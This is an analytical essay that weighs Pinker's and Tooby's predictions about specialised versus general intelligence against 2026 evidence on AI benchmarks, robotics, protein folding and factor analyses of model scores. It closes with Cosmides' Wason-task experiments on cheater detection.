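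The results of an outside test are less impressive. For *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), specialist firms wrote 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and materials science. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, came first with only 19.3%, and Fable 5.2 came second with 16.4%. The tasks are deliberately very hard, to leave room for future models to improve. Some scores are also low because the models refuse certain work in biology and cybersecurity. The results show that a model can have a wide range and still fail most of the hardest jobs, but they don't mean that it is useless at ordinary legal or financial work.

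The first prediction, that no single learner would master many fields, still holds if mastery means beating the best specialist on every difficult task. By a looser standard, it failed for work done on a computer. One network can solve research-level mathematics, repair software and read a string quartet, which makes it very different from the idiot savants Pinker and Tooby described.

### Common sense

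Language models acquired a good deal of common sense without anyone writing the core set of truths and rules that Pinker had expected it to require.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, tried Fable 5.2 on a range of jobs. He asked it to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which parks and water systems local governments were planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. Mollick did not show that the business would make money. He called the model "Jagged AGI" because it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, though he no longer thinks simple errors are the main reason.

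Judging what someone wants is also part of common sense, and models are less reliable at it. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often does something other than what the user meant. His evidence is users' reactions, not a controlled test. Still, it fits Pinker's old observation that problems that are easy for people can be hard for machines, even for a system that has passed most of the tests Pinker had in mind.

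### Puzzles made from core knowledge

School-style tests can't easily show whether a model has learned an idea or has seen a similar question before. François Chollet, a software engineer, designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to reduce this problem. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that a shape falls until it hits a wall, or that the largest object changes colour.

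Chollet wanted the ARC puzzles to require no schooling, so he built them from what the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls core knowledge, a small set of ideas that infants are said to have from the start. They include the ideas that objects hold together and continue to exist, that some things pursue goals, and that things can be counted and have shapes and positions. Cosmides and Tooby used the same kind of research on infants to argue that a mind needs built-in expectations. If they were right about machines too, a network that starts with random weights should do badly at ARC unless engineers give it this knowledge.

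Language models did badly on these tests for several years. In 2025 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, introduced a harder set called ARC-AGI-2. At least two people had solved each of its puzzles within two attempts, but OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% that May. By December, ARC Prize had measured 54.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaced the grids with small games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, discover what the controls do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model on unpublished games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

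The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and sends back its moves. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories. The Standard result is the fairer comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter result is closer to what Astra can do with the memory OpenAI designed for it.

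With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of the levels. The human figures came from about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles. The count covers only moves within the game, so it leaves out what the people or the model had learned beforehand.

Astra may have learned core knowledge, or OpenAI may have trained it to pass this sort of test. There is reason to suspect some training towards the older puzzles. OpenAI trained an early version of o3 on many of the public ARC puzzles. In 2025, ARC Prize also noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly named the colours in a puzzle even though the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC, so the model had probably seen a lot of ARC material. ARC-AGI-3 has public sample games as well, so a developer could make thousands of similar ones, and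 outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data to see whether OpenAI did.

Memorised answers would not have been enough for the unpublished games, though. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation for each game that recorded where objects were, how they affected each other and which moves to make next. Astra used ideas about objects, space and goals to deal with situations it had not seen before.

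If Astra learned these ideas mainly from ordinary text and images, general training can supply what Cosmides and Tooby thought a programmer would have to build in. If it learned them from thousands of practice games, general training was not enough, and engineers had to train it for this kind of task. In both cases, a network acquired the ideas by training, and nobody had to write a module for objects or one for goals. Neither case explains how babies come to have these ideas, because Astra learned from material made by people who already understood objects and goals. ARC Prize says that Astra's result is not artificial general intelligence, partly because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

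### How much was due to compute?

Pinker's second prediction was that more compute would not be enough. The compute used to train a language model is roughly

compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of pieces of text

because each weight takes part in about two operations when the network predicts a piece of text and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion pieces of text, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

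The same compute can produce better or worse models, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a network with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion pieces of text. The researchers then used a similar amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a network a quarter of that size, on nearly five times as much text. Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on a large set of exam questions, compared with 60% for Gopher, which was too big for the amount of data it was trained on.

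Human feedback can matter more than size for how useful a model is. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used people's example answers and ratings to train a model with 1.3 billion weights. Raters preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Feedback can also come from automatic checking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Guo, Yang and colleagues, describes a model whose score on a school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% when a program rewarded it for correct answers, without anyone showing it how to reason step by step.

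Better network designs and training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given result. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months since 2012. But they attributed between 60% and 95% of recent improvement to the use of more compute.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on whether anyone can divide the credit this way. They found that most of the gain in efficiency up to 2023 came from replacing older networks with transformers, and that the advantage of transformers grows with scale. Suppose an older network needs *C*^1.1 units of compute to match a transformer that uses *C* units. The older network then needs about 4 times as much compute as the transformer when *C* is a million, and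 about 16 times as much when *C* is a trillion. In that case it makes little sense to ask whether the algorithm or the compute was responsible for the gain, because the algorithm would have helped much less without the compute.

Pinker was therefore right that processing power doesn't solve problems on its own, and extra compute can even make results worse. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable's score on a coding test fell when testers moved it from its second-highest thinking setting to the highest, which cost an average of $44.70 per task. In Astra's games, better memory helped more than extra reasoning. On the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum, but with the better memory it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with its reasoning switched off.

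But the remark was meant to explain why nobody should expect a dramatic change, and on that point it misled people. It left open how hard the remaining work would be. In the comment that New Savanna reproduces, Aaronson had dismissed Ray Kurzweil's idea that human-level AI would follow once computers had as many cycles as the brain. A fairly simple learning method and a huge amount of text were enough to turn extra compute into new abilities for years. The riskier form of the prediction, that this would soon stop, has been wrong so far.

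### Cars that drive themselves

In July 2022, on Aaronson's blog, Pinker thought that AI drivers were still years or decades away from overtaking human ones.

In some cities it took about three years. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers over 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, but such crashes are so rare that the margin of error is wide. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, and the result applies only to places where Waymo had chosen to operate. In December 2025 the company had to recall its software because some of its cars had driven past school buses stopped for children.

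These cars depend on a lot of purpose-built equipment, including laser scanners, radar and detailed maps. But Waymo no longer builds all of the intelligence from scratch. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with two main parts. One combines the signals from the sensors and reacts quickly. The other is a version of Gemini, Google's general model, that Waymo has trained further on driving. It can use its knowledge of the world to make sense of rare events, such as a burning car. In 2026 Waymo also adapted a general video-generating model to simulate drives in situations its cars had hardly ever met, including a tornado.

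Pinker's doubts about putting ChatGPT in charge of a taxi have held up. Nobody has done it, and a general chatbot would be a slow and expensive driver. But Waymo's engineers evidently think general training can help a car drive.

### Robots in the kitchen

Robots have made much less progress with housework. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) points out that cars were useful before they could drive themselves, so millions of people bought them and produced driving data. Nobody buys a household robot that can't do housework, so there is no comparable record of robots washing up. To make up for this, one Chinese company pays people about $12 per usable hour of housework recorded with its grippers, and has collected more than a million hours of data.

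Many newer robot systems start from general networks. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a network trained first on images and text from the web and then on examples from many kinds of robot. Given an instruction such as "clean the kitchen", the model uses camera images to choose a smaller step, such as picking up a plate, and works out the arm movements. It put dishes in the sink and made beds in homes that were not in its training data. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples did not come from mobile robots doing housework. Those examples evidently helped, which wouldn't happen if each skill needed its own learner.

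A language model can now control a robot without being built for it. Anthropic says, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that Fable 5.2 solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap with physical robots, and that it could do tasks it had never been explicitly trained on. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. That was better than most systems designed to control robots, and more than twice GPT-6 Astra's 29.8%. Astra was ahead of other models in many kinds of office work, so the gap suggests that skill at office work doesn't automatically carry over to controlling robots.

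Fine movement is particularly difficult. Anthropic had a Claude model program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The model got the dog behind the ball, ready to knock it back, but wasn't good enough at noticing when the ball rolled off course and correcting the next push. The human volunteers who got that far also failed, although a researcher with more experience of robots succeeded. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026) later introduced tests designed to separate such problems from failures of planning. In some tests, the model commands the motors directly, and in others it gives higher-level instructions to a range of robot bodies.

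Success in simulation may also be weak evidence of success in real kitchens and shops. Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored zero on physical manipulation in Robots' Last Exam, a set of workplace tasks such as making milk tea and coffee. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, written after a visit to a large robotics conference in Texas, concludes that robots that can do things they were not specifically programmed to do are still a long way off. It describes real gains in hardware and test scores, but only ones an expert would notice.

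This is where Pinker's fourth prediction has done best. In 1994 he expected stock analysts to feel the threat from machines before gardeners and cooks did, and in 2026 a model can write an investment memo but can't reliably make a cup of coffee. He was less accurate about receptionists, whose work is mostly talking. His other forecast, that there would probably be no robot to put away the dishes in the twenty-first century, is still open but looks rash with 74 years left. In January 2026 the company Figure released a video of its humanoid robot emptying and refilling a dishwasher, apparently without human help, though a demonstration in a kitchen the company has chosen is very different from a product that works in any kitchen.

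### Protein structure and built-in knowledge

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Specialized systems have clearly beaten general language models at predicting this shape from the sequence of amino acids. DeepMind has published three versions of its program for this task, AlphaFold, so it is also possible to trace how much knowledge of proteins the engineers built into each one.

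The first version of AlphaFold, from 2018, used a neural network to predict the distances between a protein's amino acids. A separate procedure then searched for a shape that fitted those distances, with help from a formula that biochemists had written to keep atoms from overlapping.

AlphaFold 2, which roughly matched the accuracy of laboratory methods for many proteins in 2020, used a single learned system to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Its designers removed the separate search but built more geometry into the network. For example, if one amino acid is close to a second and the second is close to a third, the first and third can't be far apart, and the network's layout encouraged predictions that fit this constraint. Another part of the network treated each amino acid as a rigid piece and worked the same way regardless of the protein's orientation.

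AlphaFold 3, from 2024, dropped some of this. It starts with atoms in random positions and gradually moves them into place using diffusion, the same general method that many image generators use. Its designers showed it randomly rotated molecules so that it could learn that rotation doesn't change a molecule's shape, rather than building in that rule. The simpler design also made it easier to include DNA, RNA and drugs. The system keeps the triangle calculations and still compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives, so it still has plenty of biology built in.

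Built-in knowledge therefore increased in one respect between the first two versions and decreased between the second and third. Apple's *SimpleFold* (2025) went further. It predicts proteins' shapes with ordinary transformer layers and no triangle calculations, and comes fairly close to AlphaFold 2 on standard tests. However, most of the millions of structures it trained on were predictions by earlier specialised systems, so the data may have reintroduced some of the knowledge that Apple left out of the design.

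General models have also begun to contribute. The virus shells that carry gene therapies consist of many copies of a few proteins, and Hindustan Times reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable with fewer restrictions, found a new way to predict the structure of a whole shell. It modelled 28 of 34 shells accurately. A human biologist might also find such a method, so this doesn't show that a language model can replace AlphaFold. Specialisation still helps here, as LeCun and his co-authors argued, mostly because the problem has its own data and its own definition of a right answer.

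### General models that use specialised tools

Language models increasingly use specialised programs for some tasks instead of doing everything themselves. A model can multiply two large numbers by writing and running a line of code, or help a biologist by sending a sequence to a structure predictor and reading the result. Developers train models to decide when a tool would help, what input to give it and whether to rely on its output.

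This arrangement looks a lot like Tooby's collection of specialists, except that engineers don't have to write all the rules for choosing between them. A general model chooses, using the same knowledge of language and the world that it uses for everything else. This is closer to Fodor's picture, in which specialised systems serve a general one, than to a mind made only of modules.

A general model can also write specialized programs. In experiments by ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra could write and run code while it played the ARC games. In a maze full of guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added separate programs for handling combat, predicting where the patrols would go, and checking those predictions against what happened. Pinker's contraption of gadgets fairly describes the result, but nobody had designed the gadgets in advance. A single learner wrote them during one game and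 would have written different ones for a different game.

Sometimes the subagents that share a task aren't specialised. According to Hindustan Times, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system, and the model spent eight days directing more than 1,000 subagents that wrote, tested and reviewed the code. Dividing the work made sense, as it does in any large company, even though the subagents could have done each other's jobs.

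### Pinker's examples from 2022

Pinker told Aaronson's readers in June 2022 that people weren't using GPT-3 for email, articles or legal briefs except as a stunt, and he offered this as evidence against it. That has since changed for all three uses, though to different degrees.

Email was the easiest task. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that writing accounted for about 40% of work-related messages to ChatGPT in June 2025. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, people asked the model to edit, criticise or translate something they had already written. These are practical uses, though the model more often assists the writer than replaces them. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* found that use kept growing, with the average business user sending 3.5 times as many requests a week to the company's most capable models in late November 2026 as in April.

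Models also write newspaper articles, and the newspapers often don't tell readers. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,000 articles from American newspapers through a program that detects AI writing, and estimated that AI had written all or part of about 9% of them. Such detectors make mistakes, and the figure doesn't measure the articles' quality. But Pinker's claim was about whether people would rely on these systems for real work, and some newspapers clearly do.

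Legal briefs are a more mixed case. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. Testers now look for this failure. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test in which the model has to find the relevant facts in several documents and produce a finished piece of legal work, which scores zero if it contains a single invented citation. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2, but that comparison doesn't show how often it failed. Kan and colleagues found legal tasks so difficult for current models that they had to award partial credit to see much difference between the models. Lawyers do use language models to draft briefs, but they have good reason to check every line.

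The following month Pinker brought up driving, which specialized systems do with some help from general models. No machine looks after babies. Andrew Gauthier raised that example in his reply to Pinker, but it is still the best one for Pinker's side. A model can tell a parent what a rash might be, but minding a baby also means noticing that she has gone quiet, picking her up without hurting her and keeping her away from the stairs. Those jobs require senses and hands, and a robot would have to do them reliably every time, because a parent can't correct a mistake afterwards the way a lawyer can correct a draft.

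## Do AI abilities rise together or separately?

If Pinker and Tooby were right that gains in one field don't carry over to others, a language model's score in law should not predict its score in chemistry well. Psychologists have compared people in this way for more than a century, and researchers now do the same with models.

### The g factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. For instance, people with large vocabularies are, on average, better at spatial puzzles. Ilić and Gignac (2023) report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* that the average correlation between people's scores on different tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. Psychologists summarise the pattern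 with a single statistical factor called g, for general intelligence.

One way to calculate such a factor is to find the first principal component. Suppose that many people take ten tests. The first step is to rescale each test so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 1. Each test then gets a weight, *w*, and each person gets a summary score:

summary score = *w*₁ × score on test 1 + *w*₂ × score on test 2 + … + *w*₁₀ × score on test 10

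The first principal component is the set of weights that spreads the summary scores as widely as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would automatically produce a bigger spread. The ten tests have a total variance of 10, so dividing the variance of the summary score by 10 gives the share of the total variance it captures.

If the tests are all uncorrelated, the summary score has a variance of 1 whatever the weights, and the first component holds 10% of the total. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.7, the best weights are equal, and the share is

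(1 + 9 × 0.7) ÷ 10 = 73%

Factor analysis, a closely related method, leaves out variation specific to a single test, so it would give 70% for the same scores. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50%.

In a small sample, even random scores produce a first component above 10%, because some tests correlate by chance. Researchers therefore often repeat the calculation on random numbers and keep only components larger than chance would produce.

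### Does g extend beyond humans?

Pinker has long defended g as a measure of how people differ. In July 2022 Sarah Constantin, a guest writer on Aaronson's blog, used this against Pinker's claim that superintelligence is a meaningless idea. According to Aaronson, she pointed out that g accounts for much of the variation in people's test results and correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the brain's cortex. She asked why it should stop making sense just beyond the highest level that any human happens to have reached.

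Pinker answered that g was "completely irrelevant to AI" because it is a statistical summary of differences among people and has little to do with how thinking works. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a more powerful engine may well also have better suspension and a better sound system, but nobody can learn how an engine works from the rating, and imagining a car with an enormous rating doesn't help anyone build one. He also said that if superintelligence just meant very high IQ scores, it had existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any person. He thought it made no sense to ask for the IQ of GPT-3.

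Aaronson did not try to defend g. He said that by superintelligence he meant something that surpassed John von Neumann in understanding and insight as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person, not something with more memory or faster calculation. He also argued that people can think of phones and aeroplanes as mere tools only because people can still do so many things that machines can't.

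Pinker was right that g describes differences within a group and doesn't explain them. A group of models can therefore have a g factor, but a single model can't. His car example also shows how a common factor could mislead. Expensive cars have better engines and better sound systems because their makers spend more on both, but improving the engine doesn't improve the sound.

### One factor in hundreds of models

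Ilić and Gignac treated 591 language models like people taking 12 tests covering mathematics, reading, common sense and specialised knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

That is a stronger general factor than psychologists usually find in people. This may be partly because the models' tests were very long, which makes scores more precise. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests also had more in common with one another than a full set of human intelligence tests does, because none measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor measures intelligence or only how much a model has learned.

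Later analyses used newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one factor in scores from a public leaderboard. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used the same leaderboard in July 2026, when it listed 421 model versions, some of them the same model at different thinking settings. Only 96 had scores on all 12 tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected results for 39 models on 14 tests, but only 19 models had scores on all five tests in the main analysis. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers tests created since 2023 and fills in missing scores with estimates based on similar models.

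| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variance in the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those created since 2023 | about 50% |

The shares of variance aren't strictly comparable, because some come from factor analysis and others from principal components. They also depend on the choice of tests. Krakauer's five tests are old and popular, and almost every developer tried to raise its scores on them.

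Researchers don't agree that one factor is enough. Zhu reports that *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight factors in the results of 60 models on 44 tests, using a looser rule for which factors to keep. The *ADELE technical blog* mentions an earlier analysis that found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The blog also notes that psychologists took decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and that AI may need a different set.

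Still, a model's average score on some tests predicts its score on others fairly well. For each of four tests of paid work and tool use, Zhu predicted the models' scores from their results on the other 11 tests. A simple average of those results accounted for 77% of the differences between models. Using three factors raised this only to 81%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has turned this regularity into a scale. Its Capabilities Index combines 39 tests and gives every model one number for capability, *C*, and every test one number for difficulty, *D*. The expected score is

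expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

where *s* is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. If *s* is 0.1, a model 10 points higher should score 73%, and one 20 points higher should score 88%. As Epoch AI explains, the index makes it possible to compare models from different years, even after the older tests have become too easy to tell new models apart.

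The index assumes that a single dimension is enough to describe a model's abilities, so a rising line on its chart can't show that those abilities rise together. Better evidence is that models' actual scores are close to the ones the formula predicts. Epoch AI also compared pairs of tests and found a median correlation of 0.73 between their rankings of models. The correlations were nearly as high between tests from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, as between tests from the same field.

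### What else could make scores rise together?

Tests can correlate even if no ability helps any other. Suppose developers improve ten unrelated skills every year, with a separate team for each. If a model's release date accounts for half the variance in scores on each skill's test, and nothing else connects the scores, every pair of tests will correlate at 0.5. The first principal component will then account for (1 + 9 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 55% of the variance.

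Krakauer tested this by subtracting the score predicted from each model's release date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and every pair of tests still correlated positively. When Zhu made a similar correction, the first factor's share of the tests' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with only 96 model versions, the margin of error on that drop included zero. Both results suggest that models released at about the same time still differ in general ability.

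Model size is another possible cause. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general score and its number of weights, but they didn't remove the effect of size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, did so for 19 short tests of reasoning and general knowledge. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so models of the same size that did better on one test still tended to do better on others. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. However, the thesis also shows that this factor splits into several when the scores are rescaled, whether or not the calculation includes size, which makes it hard to attribute the factor to size alone.

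Of these researchers, only Zhu tried to correct for compute directly, using the 58 model versions for which compute figures were available. Correcting for both compute and release date didn't reduce the general factor any more than correcting for release date alone, perhaps because newer models also tend to use more compute.

Two other possible causes are harder to control for. Most developers train on much the same web text, and they aim for high scores on the same well-known tests. None of these analyses controls for either, and outsiders rarely know enough about a model's training to try.

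Gains that size or release date explains should still count as evidence of general ability if the developer didn't have to work on each one separately. If a developer makes a network larger and it improves at law and chemistry without separate work on either, its gains are general. Subtracting the effect of size would remove this evidence against Pinker and Tooby.

### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated but rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Pinker's car example fits this second world. Test scores would look much the same in both.

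Epoch AI found a second, weaker component in its data. Models that scored high on it were good at using computers to carry out long tasks, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on making Claude good at coding and using tools, and this apparently hadn't made it equally good at mathematics. Epoch AI considers this only slight evidence for the contingent world, because the component was barely larger than chance would produce. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is probably stronger evidence, though that training might also help with other tasks.

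A direct test would need an unusual task that no developer had trained for. If models' scores on it still rose with their general ability, that would favour the deep explanation. Such a task is hard to find, because only the developers know what their models were trained on.

### Do gains in one skill cost another?

If Tooby's iron law holds, models should show trade-offs between skills, and Krakauer appears to have found some. He subtracted the first component from the scores on five tests and found that seven of the ten pairwise correlations were negative. He concluded that knowledge trades off against programming, and school arithmetic against competition mathematics.

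But subtracting each model's average score itself produces negative correlations, because a model that scores above its own average on one test must score below it on at least one other. Krakauer's average correlation was −0.24, close to the −0.25 that the subtraction would produce between every pair of five equally correlated tests, even if improving one skill never weakened another.

Competition mathematics and hard science questions kept a positive correlation of 0.59, while school arithmetic and hard science questions had a correlation of −0.80. Models may therefore have somewhat different strengths, but 19 models are too few to establish a lasting pattern. Kearns's correction for size is a better test of the iron law, because the law is most plausible for programs of a fixed size. After that correction, the correlations between a few pairs of tests became slightly negative, but the average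 stayed well above zero.

### Uneven profiles

Even with a strong common factor, a model can be better at some things than others. In OpenAI's table of September 2026, for example, GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of the best Claude model on FrontierMath but well behind it on Humanity's Last Exam.

One factor can account for most of the variance in scores even if the best models rank differently from test to test. If it accounts for 75%, the other 25% means that a model's score on a test typically differs by half a standard deviation (√0.25) from the score its general level would predict. That gap is small compared with the difference between an old model and a new one, but it can easily determine which of two top models scores higher, because their general levels are nearly the same.

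A common factor would also fail to reveal a weakness that all the models share. Calculating the factor starts with shifting the scores on each test so that they average 0, which removes any information about how hard the test was for the models as a group. If every model scored 40 points lower on one test, the correlations between tests would stay the same.

Haznitrama and colleagues looked for weaknesses of this kind by giving ten models from 2025 some tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player opens boxes to find a hidden token. The token then moves to a box that hasn't held it before, and the search continues until every box has had a turn. A good player avoids boxes that can't contain the token. The score is

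score = share of tokens found × (1 − avoidable errors ÷ valid guesses)

so someone who finds every token but makes 2 avoidable errors in 40 guesses scores 0.95. Eleven volunteers averaged 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The models always had such a record, but GPT-5 scored only 0.63 when it saw the boxes as pictures. When it also had a description in words, which added no new information, it scored 0.99. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easier picture version, and its results varied enormously between three identical attempts.

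People and models also did worse on different versions of the same puzzle. In a test of completing a grid of patterns, people got 81% right with pictures but only about 43% with letters and symbols. The models did better with the symbols. Newer models may have overcome some of these weaknesses, since GPT-6 Astra can beat most people at ARC Prize's visual games. But the same study that found one factor across 156 models also found large failures on tasks that people manage easily, so a shared factor is compatible with such failures.

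Uneven ability matters most when users can't predict it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. An AI's high average score is little help to users who can't tell which kind of task they have.

### One factor doesn't mean one mechanism

Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistic from g as a cause. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, but the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor could arise without any general ability.

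If a mind had 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test drew on 70 of them at random, any two tests would share 49 abilities on average, so their scores would correlate at about 49 ÷ 70, or 0.7. The first component of ten such tests would explain about 73% of the variance, as in the earlier example, even though the abilities are all separate. A machine made of modules could therefore have a strong common factor, and Pinker could accept every percentage in the table without changing his view of the mind.

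Mutualism is a different explanation, in which abilities start out separate but developing one makes it easier to develop others. Learning to read, for instance, makes it easier to learn history. On this account, gains carry over from one field to another even though no single ability is responsible. So testing whether training in one field helps in others wouldn't show how many mechanisms a system has.

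Experiments that change a model's training are better evidence of whether skills carry over between fields than correlations between finished models. For example, training the household robot system π0.5 on other kinds of data helped it with housework. Results like this count against the claim that gains stay within one field. The evidence against Tooby's stronger claim is greater, because scores on different tests rise together even among models of similar size. Pinker's more modest view, that skill at one task gives a system little ability at unrelated ones, is partly right about today's models, because training in one field often helps in others but developers still have to pay for specialised data.

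## Does human reasoning about cheating require a built-in module?

Correlations between test scores can't show how many mechanisms a mind has, so evolutionary psychologists looked for experiments that could. The best-known experiments use a logic puzzle that the English psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966.

### Wason's four cards

Four cards lie on a table. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, T, 4 and 7. The rule is that any card with an A on one side has a 4 on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the cards follow the rule?

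The answer is A and 7. Only a card with an A and a number other than 4 can break the rule. The A might have the wrong number on its back, and the 7 might have an A. The T doesn't matter because the rule is only about cards with an A, and the 4 doesn't matter because no letter on its back could break the rule. Most people choose the A alone or the A and the 4. According to *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*, only about 10% get it right.

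Now suppose each card stands for a person in a bar, with their drink on one side and their age on the other. The cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. Most people see at once that they need to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the puzzle has the same form as before. According to *Reason and less*, the share of correct answers typically rises from about 6% to about 80%. Psychologists call this a content effect, because the content of the rule changes how well people reason about it.

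### Cassava and tattoos

Cosmides thought evolution could explain the effect. Biologists had shown that trading favours can't evolve in a species unless its members can spot those who take a benefit and give nothing back. She therefore proposed that people have a specialised procedure for detecting cheaters, which checks anyone who has taken the benefit and anyone who hasn't met the requirement for it. In the bar, those are the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

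Most psychologists at the time preferred the simpler explanation that students know about the rule against under-age drinking and can easily think of someone breaking it, whereas they have no memories of cards with an A and a 7.

To separate the two explanations, Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, used rules her participants could not have met before, such as that any man who eats cassava root must have a tattooed face. She put the same rule into two stories about an invented culture. In one, cassava was a rationed benefit, and a man needed the tattoo to earn it. In the other, men with tattoos lived in a different place from men without them, and perhaps ate whatever was available there.

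Each experiment had 24 Harvard students, who each solved four problems. In the first experiment, the exchange rule was a law of the invented culture. In the second, it was a bargain between two people. These are the percentages who chose the logically correct cards:

| Rule | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar exchange of a benefit for a cost | 75% | 71% |
| Unfamiliar factual rule | 21% | 25% |
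| Abstract rule about letters and numbers | 25% | 29% |
| Familiar factual rule about travel | 46% | 38% |

If familiarity explained the results, the travel rule should have been easier than the one about cassava and tattoos. Other psychologists replicated the main result. *Darwinian algorithms and the Wason selection task* (1993) reports the same advantage for exchange rules, based on four experiments with 760 people.

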